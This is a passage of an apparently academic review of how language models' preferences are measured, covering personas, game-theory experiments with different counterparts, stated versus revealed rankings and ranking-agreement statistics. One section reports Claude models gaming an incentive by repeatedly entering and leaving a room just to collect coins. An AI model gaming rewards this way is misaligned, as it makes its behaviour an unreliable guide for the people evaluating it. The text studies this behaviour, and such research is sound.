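Research on models' internal activity gives some support to the view that preferences belong to personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks as the default assistant and as several other characters, including an evil one. The evil persona's scores for the tasks correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so the two orderings were almost unrelated. The researchers then trained a probe to read the assistant's preferences from the network's activity. When they applied it to the evil persona, its predictions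 correlated with that persona's own scores at 0.243, whereas simply copying the assistant's scores would have given −0.146. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the share of choices for the first task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average across six personas.

The personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms for evaluating tasks, but they score different tasks highly. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all of them. They suggest that personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, since having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences. The evidence is still thin, because the correlation of 0.243 is weak, the attempt to steer choices failed on a larger Qwen model, and the probe did not transfer between that model's assistant and a version trained to be a sadist.

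A writing task may not change the model's persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. A model writing a vlog script could likewise remain the same assistant and choose the country it expects a vlogger to name. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. If the model is only guessing what the user wants, the new ranking belongs to an imagined vlogger, and the assistant's own ranking may not have changed.

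## Whether the counterpart changes the ranking, and whether it should

A model's ranking can reasonably change with the counterpart even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose a model ranks summarising a contract with another model above summarising it with a person. The ranking may reflect a preference between the two partnerships, or only a prediction that the other model will do its half faster. In the second case, the model has the same preference for a quick summary with either partner.

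### Outcomes and actions

The stag hunt, a game from game theory, shows the difference between ranking outcomes and ranking actions. A model and its counterpart each choose whether to hunt together or alone. Choosing to hunt together gives the model a payoff of 4 if its counterpart does the same and 0 if it doesn't, while choosing to hunt alone always gives 3. The model prefers 4 to 3 and 3 to 0, whoever its counterpart is.

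If the other party joins with probability p, joining has an expected payoff of 4p, which exceeds the 3 from not joining when p is above 0.75. If the model thinks a copy of itself is 90 per cent likely to join and a stranger 60 per cent, joining is worth 3.6 with the copy and 2.4 with the stranger. The model should therefore rank joining first with the copy and second with the stranger. Its ranking of actions reverses between the two counterparts (Kendall's W = 0) while its ranking of payoffs stays the same (W = 1), so a changed ranking of actions does not indicate unstable preferences.

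The threshold also depends on how much the model cares about the other party. Suppose the other party faces the same payoffs, and the model values each of that party's points at w of its own. If the other party hunts alone, it gets 3 whatever the model does. If it tries to cooperate, it gets 4 when the model joins and 0 when the model doesn't. Joining is then better when p is above 0.75/(1 + w). At w = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the model should join the stranger too. So if a model joins people but not machines, we can't tell from its choices alone whether it thinks people are more likely to cooperate or cares more about them.

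The six tasks in the earlier example mix outcomes with actions. "Translating a recipe with Party K" describes an action whose result depends partly on what Party K does. To get a ranking of outcomes, the researcher has to describe the finished result, including who did what and how well.

Researchers can also estimate a language model's preferences over outcomes separately from its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes outcomes by the language model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental result. The researchers fitted a decision model to answers to direct questions and used it to predict how games would end. The predictions differed from the observed results most consistently on the language model's own payoff, so even a good estimate of its preferences may not predict how it acts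 with a partner.

### What a counterpart label can change

Describing Party K as a person or as a copy of the model can change the model's predictions of what Party K will do, the weight it gives to Party K's outcomes, and the role it adopts. An experiment needs a separate control for each of these effects.

To rule out expectations, the researcher can tell the model what Party K has already done. Once Party K has joined the hunt, joining yields 4 and hunting alone yields 3, whoever Party K is. If the ranking of actions still varies with the label, expectations about what Party K will do can't be the reason. She can also ask how likely Party K is to join and check whether the answers predict the choices. She should ask this in a separate conversation, because a model that has just given a low estimate may hunt alone to be consistent with it.

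A past record gives the model better evidence of what a counterpart will do than a label does. If the prompt states that Party K joined seven of its last ten hunts, the researcher can compare this with a version in which a random device with the same record decides for Party K. Party K should still receive the payoff in both versions, so that any concern for Party K affects both choices equally. A model that treats the two versions alike is responding to the numbers, while one that treats them differently is responding to whether an agent makes the decision.

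Concern for the counterpart is easiest to see in a dictator game with no possible repayment, because the counterpart makes no decisions. Expectations about how it will act therefore cannot explain any difference between a gift to a person and a gift to an AI system.

The model's role is harder to control, because "a copy of yourself" describes the model as well as its partner. It helps to swap the names of two counterparts while keeping everything else about them the same, or to change the identity that the prompt gives the tested model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a test with true and false identity cues. ChatGPT-4o's preference score for GPT over Gemini fell from 0.943 with a true cue to 0.002 with a false one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for Gemini fell from 0.895 to 0.118 against Claude, and from 0.989 to 0.556 against GPT. Much of the apparent self-preference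 therefore depended on which model the prompt said the tested model was.

### Measuring a counterpart effect

Suppose the six-task test produces the orders below. Each column ranks the tasks by their average rank across the four paraphrases.

| Task | Person | Another developer's model | Copy | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fractions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Bug | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
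| Recipe | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Contract | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Spreadsheet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Three of the paraphrases give exactly these orders, and the fourth swaps the bottom two tasks for every counterpart. The researcher calculates W across the four wordings for each counterpart and gets 0.979 each time. She then calculates W across the four counterparts, using the columns of the table, and gets 0.714. Both figures come from four rankings of six tasks, so they are directly comparable. Averaging over wordings removes some noise, so if the counterpart made no difference, the second figure should be at least about as high as the first.

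W doesn't show which tasks moved, and it can stay high even when the favourite changes, as in the ten-option example, where it stayed at 0.994. She therefore also divides up the variance in all 16 rankings. Differences between tasks that hold for every counterpart account for 66 per cent, which equals W for the pooled rankings (0.66). Another 32 per cent is option-by-counterpart variance, which comes from tasks changing place when the counterpart changes, and differences between wordings account for the remaining 2 per cent. Nearly half of the option-by-counterpart variance comes from one task, explaining fractions, which drops to fifth place when Party K is a copy.

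A permutation test shows whether chance could produce such a pattern. If the counterpart made no difference, the counterpart labels on the four rankings collected under one wording would be interchangeable. The researcher therefore shuffles the labels and recalculates the option-by-counterpart variance each time. She shuffles only within each wording so that she doesn't mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the counterpart. Of the 13,824 distinct arrangements, only the original reaches 32 per cent, so the p-value is about 0.00007.

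With two counterparts and four wordings, the test has only eight distinct arrangements of the counterpart labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.125, however large the effect. Getting below 0.05 would take at least six wordings. Even a very low p-value would show only that the label matters. Finding out why would require the controls for expectations, concern and role.

*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, uses part of this analysis. For each of 22 models, it ranked eight languages by how often the model refused requests in them, with a separate ranking for each of three types of power-shifting request, then calculated W across the three rankings. Agreement was higher than expected by chance in 21 models. The average of the three rankings also correlated positively with a ranking from control requests in 21 models. The same steps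 would work with counterparts in place of request types.

No published study appears to report W for one model's ranking of options across different counterparts. The existing experiments mostly measure how a single decision changes with the counterpart, such as how much money to send or whether to cooperate. Asking a model which partner it would choose produces a ranking of counterparts rather than of options.

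### Money sent to people, AI agents and devices

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used several of these controls in a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. In a separate call, the researchers asked the model how much it would expect back if it sent all $10. They described the other player as a person, as a regular user of AI assistants, or as an AI agent. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B before the researchers trained it further. Blank cells mark missing comparisons.

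| | Person | AI user | AI agent | Random device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected back from $10 | $11.30 | $10.60 | $14.48 | |
| Sent with no record | $1.54 | $0.42 | $1.04 | |
| Sent after ten generous exchanges | $6.21 | $5.99 | | $5.13 |
| Sent after ten exploitative exchanges | $3.93 | $3.26 | | $3.64 |
| Given when nothing can come back | $0 | $0 | | |

The model predicted that AI agents would return the most, but it sent the most to people. It also predicted that each of the three counterparts would return more than $10, so by its own estimates it would have gained on average by sending everything, yet it sent less than $2. Its predictions therefore don't explain how much it sent. Generosity doesn't seem to explain the difference between people and AI users either, because the model gave both nothing when repayment was impossible.

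The counterpart's record affected the amount sent more than whether the counterpart was labeled a person or a device. The model sent $2.28 more to a person with a generous record than to one with an exploitative record, and at most $1.08 less to a device than to a person with the same record. But learning from the record doesn't fully explain the model's choices, since it sent more to a person who had exploited ten previous players than to a person with no record.

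The way the researchers presented the game also affected how much the model sent. With a protocol published earlier by Xie and colleagues, the same model sent between $3.30 and $3.80 to people and AI users alike. The amounts differed more between the two setups than between counterparts within either setup, which is a reason to be cautious about the small differences in the second row of the table, which come from a single model.

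*Social Priors* mostly studies models that the researchers deliberately changed. They trained copies of Qwen on four sets of invented documents, built from the same 1,625 scenarios but giving AI users different motives. One set described users as mostly helping others and another as mostly exploiting them. The copy trained on the exploitative set sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Reluctance to give people money can't explain the gap, because the person would still have received whatever the device did not return. Sending money to the device was also the worse financial decision, since the record showed that little would come back.

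Expectations did not fully explain how much these models sent either. When an AI user had a record of ten generous exchanges, the model trained on helpful users and the model trained on exploitative users both expected to get back about $15 if they sent $10. But the model trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, and the one trained on exploitative users sent about $3.70. A researcher who had measured only the amounts sent might have wrongly concluded that the second model expected less in return.

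Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second model, OLMo 3.1, and some of the results did not replicate. After training on exploitative users, OLMo also sent more to the device than to a person with the same bad record ($3.50 against $1.50). But it sent the device even more, $6.50, after training on helpful users, whereas Qwen sent the device more after training on exploitative users. So OLMo's lower trust was not specific to people. The results show that text about people can change how a model treats them, but they don't show how large such effects are in released models.

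*Social Priors* also tests something closer to a ranking of options. The models chose between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or no one, and had to complete the task they picked. The original Qwen's scores imply that it would choose to help the user over a third party about 83 per cent of the time. After training on exploitative users, this fell to about 54 per cent. The original OLMo also preferred helping the user, but after either kind of training it preferred helping the third party. Who benefits from a task can therefore affect its rank, but the effect of the training differs between models.

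Results from the ultimatum game, in which a refused offer leaves both players with nothing, are equally mixed. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six mostly small or older models propose splits to "a person" or to another AI model. When playing for themselves, four of the models offered people 11 to 33 percentage points more than they offered AI models, while the other two offered people 8 and 22 points less.

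A proposer may offer people more because it expects them to refuse unfair splits. This could explain why GPT-5 mini, which made low offers, raised them for people. The explanation is less convincing for the DeepSeek model, whose estimated offer for a $10 pot rose from 37 to 57 per cent, because an even split would already be fair. The effect also depended on whose money was at stake. The larger Llama model offered people 22 points less than AI systems when playing for itself, but recommended offering them 15 points more when advising a human user. Testing only one of these roles would therefore have suggested the wrong direction for the other.

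### Copies and similar models

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model has less reason to vary its choice by counterpart. Suppose two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so a model that maximizes only its own points should defect against every counterpart, however trustworthy.

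A copy may be an exception, because it will probably make the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, which favours cooperation. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice count, and cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. If the copy makes the same choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise, the expected payoff is 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2q for defecting. An evidential reasoner should then cooperate when q is above 0.75. If the copy instead matches with probability q and otherwise defects regardless of the agent's choice, the threshold falls to 0.5. Two models with the same preferences can therefore act differently if they follow different decision theories or interpret "similar" differently.

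In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied nine models' stated similarity to the other player from 0 to 100 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. In the researchers' formal model, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for these payoffs once similarity exceeds 50 per cent.

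An average across models would be misleading because the other three behaved so differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. With ten samples per level, the rates are imprecise, but the differences between the models are far too large to be noise.

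The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because of what they expected the other player to do. An automated judge found appeals to the model's own payoff throughout, but few to joint welfare. Arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. Kundu and colleagues also mention a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, rather than whether the two were the same model.

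But these expectations often had little basis. When the score supposedly measured similarity in random die rolls or coin tosses, only two of five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, identified it as meaningless. Even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some trials when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. The ranking of actions can reasonably depend on whether the other player will choose alike, but similar die rolls or coin tosses are no evidence that they will.

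Researchers changed how Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 reasons about its copy by training it on prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of the same model. In its early reasoning, Kimi sometimes decided to cooperate because the copy would reach the same conclusion. Training scored each answer by the points it would earn against other answers sampled for the same prompt. Within each such group, defecting answers can never score below the average, and cooperating answers can never score above it. Over 70 training steps, this scoring pushed Kimi towards defection.

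Kimi's opinions about decision theory changed too. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. It agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. Across 130 questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way.

The payoffs and the counterpart stayed the same throughout, so Kimi could reverse its ranking of actions without valuing points differently. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Kimi always played with a copy of itself, so the games don't show whether it would treat a stranger differently.

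### The same code under different names

Author labels in code review work much like the payoffs in the stag hunt. In one test, three models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) decided whether to merge code at once or test it first. Testing took 3 minutes and merging a bug wasted 2 hours, so merging at once was better if the chance of a bug was below 2.5 per cent. The tag naming the author changed but the code did not. A reviewer that always wants to save time could sensibly merge code from a reliable author and test the same code from an unreliable one.

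Each reviewer ranked the authors differently. Compared with no tag, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's probability of merging by 0.19, and Qwen was less favourable to its own family than to other models it recognised. For gpt-oss, any name lowered the probability, but the names of OpenAI models lowered it least. The correlations between the reviewers' rankings were mostly weak or negative, which suggests that the models had not learned a common view of who writes good code.

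Reputation also can't explain why "an external assistant", a label that names no particular model, lowered gpt-oss's probability of merging by 0.20. With Qwen, invented names raised the probability by 0.08 when the instructions were in English and lowered it by 0.02 when they were in Polish. The test used only 63 pieces of code, and the models answered without reasoning first. Still, an author's reliability doesn't depend on the language of the reviewer's instructions, so Qwen's reaction to the names can't come only from a settled belief about who writes good code.

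## Whether stable stated rankings predict what models choose

A model might rank writing a poem above working on a spreadsheet under every paraphrase of the question, yet start on the spreadsheet when it can pick either task. Its ranking would then reliably describe how it answers questions but be a poor guide to what it does. A stable ranking is better evidence of a preference if it also predicts the model's choices.

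The three views differ on which choices a stated ranking should predict. If a model has one ordering of its own, that order should also appear in its choices, including in tasks where nobody asks about preferences. If the question format produces the order, the ranking may predict other answers to the same kind of question but fail elsewhere. If preferences belong to a role, the ranking should predict the model's choices in the same role.

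Predicting choices within one question format therefore doesn't show that a ranking will predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies for seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent, but those choices were answers to the same kind of question. The failure described in the title appeared when the researchers tested behaviour.

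### Sixteen values, with and without neutral answers

Much of the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues compared two rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked models questions such as which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders, using five templates with the same structure, and ranked the values by the share of comparisons each one won.

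The revealed ranking came from dilemmas in which each action represents one or more values. Reporting a lie might represent truthfulness, and letting the lie continue in order to save a life might represent protection and care. Each value behind the chosen action scored a win, and each value behind the other action scored a loss. These results were turned into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The table shows how the Spearman correlation between the stated and revealed rankings changed with the protocol. The last column shows whether more capable models had higher correlations, based on the 16 models with a capability score.

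| Where the model could answer neutrally | Correlation of stated and revealed rankings | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.20 |
| Stated questions only | Mostly higher (about 0.7 for the same model) | 0.58 |
| Stated questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. They argue that a neutral option lets the model skip pairs where it has no real preference, so that only its firmer preferences shape the stated ranking. This plausibly explains why the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.7. With 16 values, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.26, so a correlation of 0.2 could easily be chance, but 0.7 is very unlikely to be.

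Excluding neutral answers also reduces the amount of data. The design yields 1,200 stated answers per model (240 ordered pairs × 5 templates). At the lowest neutral rate, 48.2 per cent, about 620 remain. At 95 per cent, only 60 remain, an average of 7.5 comparisons per value. A value that won both of its two comparisons would rank above one that won nine out of ten. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models with more than 99 per cent neutral answers, so some of the remaining rankings may be based on very few answers.

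The templates may also have contributed to the rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The first protocol reproduced earlier work by Chiu and colleagues, whose questions varied more in wording. If it kept their questions, the rise reflects both the neutral option and the more uniform wording.

The correlation collapsed in the third protocol because many models answered "Equal" or "Depends" to most dilemmas, and Mistral's 8B models did so in nearly all of them. This left too few choices for a meaningful ranking, so the collapse does not show that these models act against their stated values. Answering "it depends" is also behaviour, since an assistant at work can often ask for more information before it acts, but a correlation that drops such answers doesn't measure it.

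Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. If the models had departed from their rankings only for lack of a reminder, this should have brought their choices closer to the rankings. Instead, the correlation between rankings and choices often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such instructions improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six.

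The scoring may partly explain why the correlation was no higher than 0.7. The instructions told the model to compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, but every value behind the chosen action was scored as a win. If creativity often appeared on the same side as truthfulness, a model that put truthfulness first would also raise creativity in the revealed ranking, even if it had ranked creativity low. The correlation would then be below 1 even for a model that followed the instructions perfectly. Simulating such a model would show the highest correlation possible under this scoring. The observed 0.7 may be closer to that maximum than it appears.

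### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked for general principles and then tested them in concrete situations. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other subjects, each with ten paraphrases. The share of answers that favour a principle is its stated probability. The share of choices that fit the principle in the concrete situations is its revealed probability. Gu and colleagues count a deviation when one principle dominates the general answers and a competing one dominates the choices. They measure its size in two ways. The first is the absolute difference:

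D = |P(A in context) − P(A stated)|

The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the stated probabilities become a worse description of the choices:

KL = P(A in context) × log[P(A in context) / P(A stated)] + P(B in context) × log[P(B in context) / P(B stated)]

Suppose a model endorses principle A in 90% of paraphrases but acts on it only 50% of the time. D is 0.4 and the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.51. If the model endorses A in 60% of paraphrases and acts on it 20% of the time, D is still 0.4, but the divergence is 0.33 because the stated answers are less one-sided.

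GPT-4.1 had an average D of 0.371 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.355. Chance accounts for some of this, since an undecided model that gave ten answers of each kind would have an average D of about 0.18. The divergences differed more, at 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply, but this doesn't follow, because both measures are calculated from the same answer frequencies and neither is a measurement of the model's internal reasoning.

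Some of the reported divergences are also doubtful. For one GPT item, D is 1, which means the model went from one extreme to the other. The formula then gives infinity, but the paper reports 2.514, so the researchers must have adjusted the probabilities. One Gemini item has a D of 0.312 and a divergence of zero. These values can't both be right, because the divergence is zero only when the probabilities are identical.

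Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84 per cent of the general questions, even when the prompt required a choice. It did choose in the concrete situations. The published gap is therefore based on two models that did state preferences between general principles.

Several of the deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two. These answers are consistent, since someone can accept sacrificing one person but not two. In response to another general question, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. It chose the better-looking partner when playing "Peter" and the richer one when playing "Kate". The switch suggests a gender stereotype, but it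 doesn't contradict a stated preference, because the general answer was a claim about people.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the concrete situations Gu and colleagues used were also hypothetical, so their study compared two kinds of stated preference. The same objection applies to the dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues used.

### Trust in people and bets on algorithms

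A bet is somewhat closer to a choice with consequences, although the money is still imaginary. For *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane and recommending music. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

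For six of the tasks, the models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of them. One predictor was 90 per cent accurate and the other 50 per cent, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. A model that always backed the predictor with the better record would therefore have chosen each side equally often. The models backed the algorithm in about 70 per cent of bets on student performance and on reoffending. They favoured it least for heart disease, where they chose it in 53 per cent of cases and the cardiologist in 35 per cent. When both predictors were algorithms with different labels, the models showed no consistent preference, so the bias came from the human and algorithm labels.

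All eight models favoured the human less often in bets than in ratings, but two favoured the same side in both. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the algorithm on the six shared tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the human, although its bets depended little on the predictors' record. GPT-4 Turbo mostly bet on the better predictor, whether human or algorithm.

Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The gap slightly reversed, with the models now favouring the algorithm more in ratings than in bets. Average ratings were now close to neutral, but the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the other way round. The paper's regressions imply the following chances of backing the better predictor.

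| Models | Better predictor | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Human | 31% | 68% |
| Mid-2024 | Algorithm | 78% | 97% |
| January 2026 | Human | 93% | 96% |
| January 2026 | Algorithm | 98% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when the human had the better record. By 2026, models nearly always bet on whichever had the better record, so the bets showed little about their preferences. The bets mostly tested whether a model could count correct predictions, which a stated attitude can't predict. The models gave their ratings without seeing any record, so a model could sensibly trust doctors in general and still bet against one who was wrong half the time.

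### Letters in four rooms

Stated interests did predict behaviour in an experiment that let models move around a virtual space. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models open questions, such as what they would most like to talk about given complete freedom. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI, creativity and language. Each model was then placed in a virtual space with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to it. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism respectively. After touring all four rooms, the model was free to move between them and read any letter.

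Each model had ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the second, the model had a budget of 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 coins while the room with criticism cost 2. In the third, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and the room with criticism earned 20. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. An even spread would be 25 per cent.

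| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When given a free choice, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read most about the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly. This shows agreement on a first choice but not on a whole ranking, because the models never ranked the other three rooms. The alternatives were also unappealing, and most models might prefer any philosophical letter to a request for a list. Offering each model the letters written for another model would test whether the stated topics mattered.

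Tagliabue and Dung argue that reading a quarter of the letters in the most expensive room still shows a strong preference. However, the prices were a weak deterrent, because a model paid once to enter and could then read any number of letters, and nobody gave it a reason to save coins. All but two of the sessions with a recorded balance ended with more than 100 coins left. Prices and rewards also started only after the fourth letter. Sonnet 4 read about ten letters per session in the reward condition, so much of its 25 per cent may come from letters it read before the rewards began.

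In their second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung used a wellbeing questionnaire instead of a ranking. The three Claude models and Hermes 3.1 70B rated 42 statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The researchers then added an irrelevant instruction to the prompt, telling the models to put the answer in a code block, end sentences with mathematical symbols, add a flower emoji after every word, assess an unrelated dialogue first, or dislike cats.

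No model's answers were stable under all of these additions. On a scale from 42 to 294, Opus 4 averaged 178 points without them and between 194 and 204 with them, although repeated runs of any one prompt had a standard deviation of less than 5. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 after the dialogue. Only three pairings of model and addition showed no significant change: Hermes with the code block, Sonnet 3.7 with the code block, and Sonnet 4 with the mathematical symbols. A model could raise its ratings on every theme equally, so a change in the total doesn't prove that the order changed. But Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave unstable reports about their wellbeing even though their stated interests predicted their reading, so success on one kind of self-report doesn't guarantee success on another.

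### Two explanations of a gap

When a model's stated ranking fails to predict its choices, the ranking may be an answer the model gives when asked, unconnected to what it does. Or the behavioural task may measure something other than preference, such as obedience to instructions or pursuit of a reward.

The room experiment gives examples of the second problem. In the reward condition, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, often without reading anything, and collected an average of 1,150 coins. Sonnet 4 did the same in several sessions. A model that does this is choosing between larger and smaller payments, and the letters hardly affect its choice. Obedience could also explain why Sonnet 3.7 read evenly when no coins were involved. In four of its ten free sessions, it read exactly two letters in each room, as if required to cover them all.

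The mismatch between predicted and actual payoffs in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes from the final round of each game. Planning ahead can't explain it, because there are no later moves to plan for. The model's stated ranking may have no effect on its choice, or something else may influence the final move.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs stated and revealed choices that differ only in their consequences. Wang and colleagues collected suitable revealed choices by having 20 models pick one of two tasks and then do it. Models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut off the output after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this cutoff when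 they chose.

The researcher with six tasks could first ask for preferences in words alone, and then show the same pairs in the same words and make the model do the task it picks. Some pairs would carry no points, and in others the task with the lower stated score would earn more. In one version the prompt would tell the model to maximise points, and in another it would say that points have no use. She could then fit

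log-odds of choosing X over Y = a × (difference in stated scores) + b × (difference in points)

separately for each version. If the ranking is idle, a is zero everywhere, even without points. If the behavioural task is at fault, a is positive without points and the points pull choices away from the ranking. A drop in a when the prompt tells the model to maximise would point to obedience.

Suppose the poem's stated score is 1 higher than the spreadsheet's, the spreadsheet earns 2 extra points, and b is 1. A model with a = 1 picks the poem 73 per cent of the time without points and 27 per cent with them. A model with an idle ranking picks it 50 per cent of the time without points and 12 per cent with them. Both models mostly choose the spreadsheet when it earns points, so a researcher who ran only that version might call both rankings idle. Sonnet 4's fall from 55 to 25 per cent in the room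 experiment looks more like the first model's.

A positive a would show only that the ranking predicts choices. The ranking and the choices could both come from something simpler, such as a tendency to favour whichever task is more common in the training text. To test this, the researcher could train a copy of the model to put the contract first when asked about its preferences, without training it on any choice of work. A second copy, trained to attribute the same order to somebody else, would control for the effect of reading about contracts. If only the first copy starts choosing the contract when it has to do the work, its stated ranking and its choices are connected. If it states the new order but chooses as before, the new ranking does not affect its choices.

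## What high agreement shows about an underlying ordering

Few researchers retrain a model to test whether its stated ranking affects its choices, so the case for an underlying ordering usually rests on agreement between rankings. A high Kendall's W supports the conclusion that the answers aren't random, since a large set of unrelated rankings would hardly ever agree closely. It also supports using the average ranking to predict new ones collected under similar conditions.

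Preferences that agree across one range of conditions may not agree across others. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, rewording the prompt significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9 per cent of cases, while changing the writing task did so in 35.6 per cent. Testing only paraphrases would therefore have greatly underestimated how much ranks change between a news article and a vlog script. Didenko and colleagues describe a more extreme case from STONIC, a benchmark that measures values in several ways. The median correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text completions of described situations was 0.04.

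Even a W of 1 doesn't show that the model's answers come from an underlying ordering, because several simpler processes lead to the same result.

### Copied lists and options that never move

If a researcher asks for a full ranking of the six tasks twenty times and always lists them in the same order, a model that copies the list back gets a W of 1. Reshuffling the list for each call would bring that model's expected W down to the chance level of 0.05. Pairwise choices have the same weakness if the task that comes earlier in the researcher's list always appears first in its pair, because a model that always picks the first option will then produce a perfect ranking with no cycles.

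Shuffling removes the false agreement, but the researcher still needs to check whether the model copied the input order. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measures this directly by computing Kendall's tau between the list a model receives and the ranking it returns. Over many shuffled lists, tau should average about 0 for a model that ignores the input order and 1 for one that copies it.

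A second check, from *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), is whether every input position supplies an equal share of the top places when the lists are randomly ordered. With six tasks, the task in any given position should reach the top two a third of the time. A model that moved the first and last tasks to the top would clearly fail this check, even though its average tau would be only about 0.07.

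One option that never moves can also raise W, as the low-ranked theme of agency may have done in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*. Take a model that puts the same option last in all 20 rankings and orders the other five at random. The fixed option has a rank sum of 6 × 20 = 120, which is 50 above the average of 70. Each of the others has an expected rank of 3 and so an expected rank sum of 60, which is 10 below the average. These differences add 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000 to S, the spread of the rank sums. Chance adds a little more. A random rank from 1 to 5 has a variance of 2, so the sum of 20 such ranks has a variance of 40, and the five options together add 200. With six options and 20 rankings, S can be at most 7,000, so

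expected W = (3,000 + 200) / 7,000 = 0.457

Collecting more rankings would barely lower the expected agreement, because it never falls below 0.43. Leaving out the fixed option and re-ranking the other five lowers it to 0.05.

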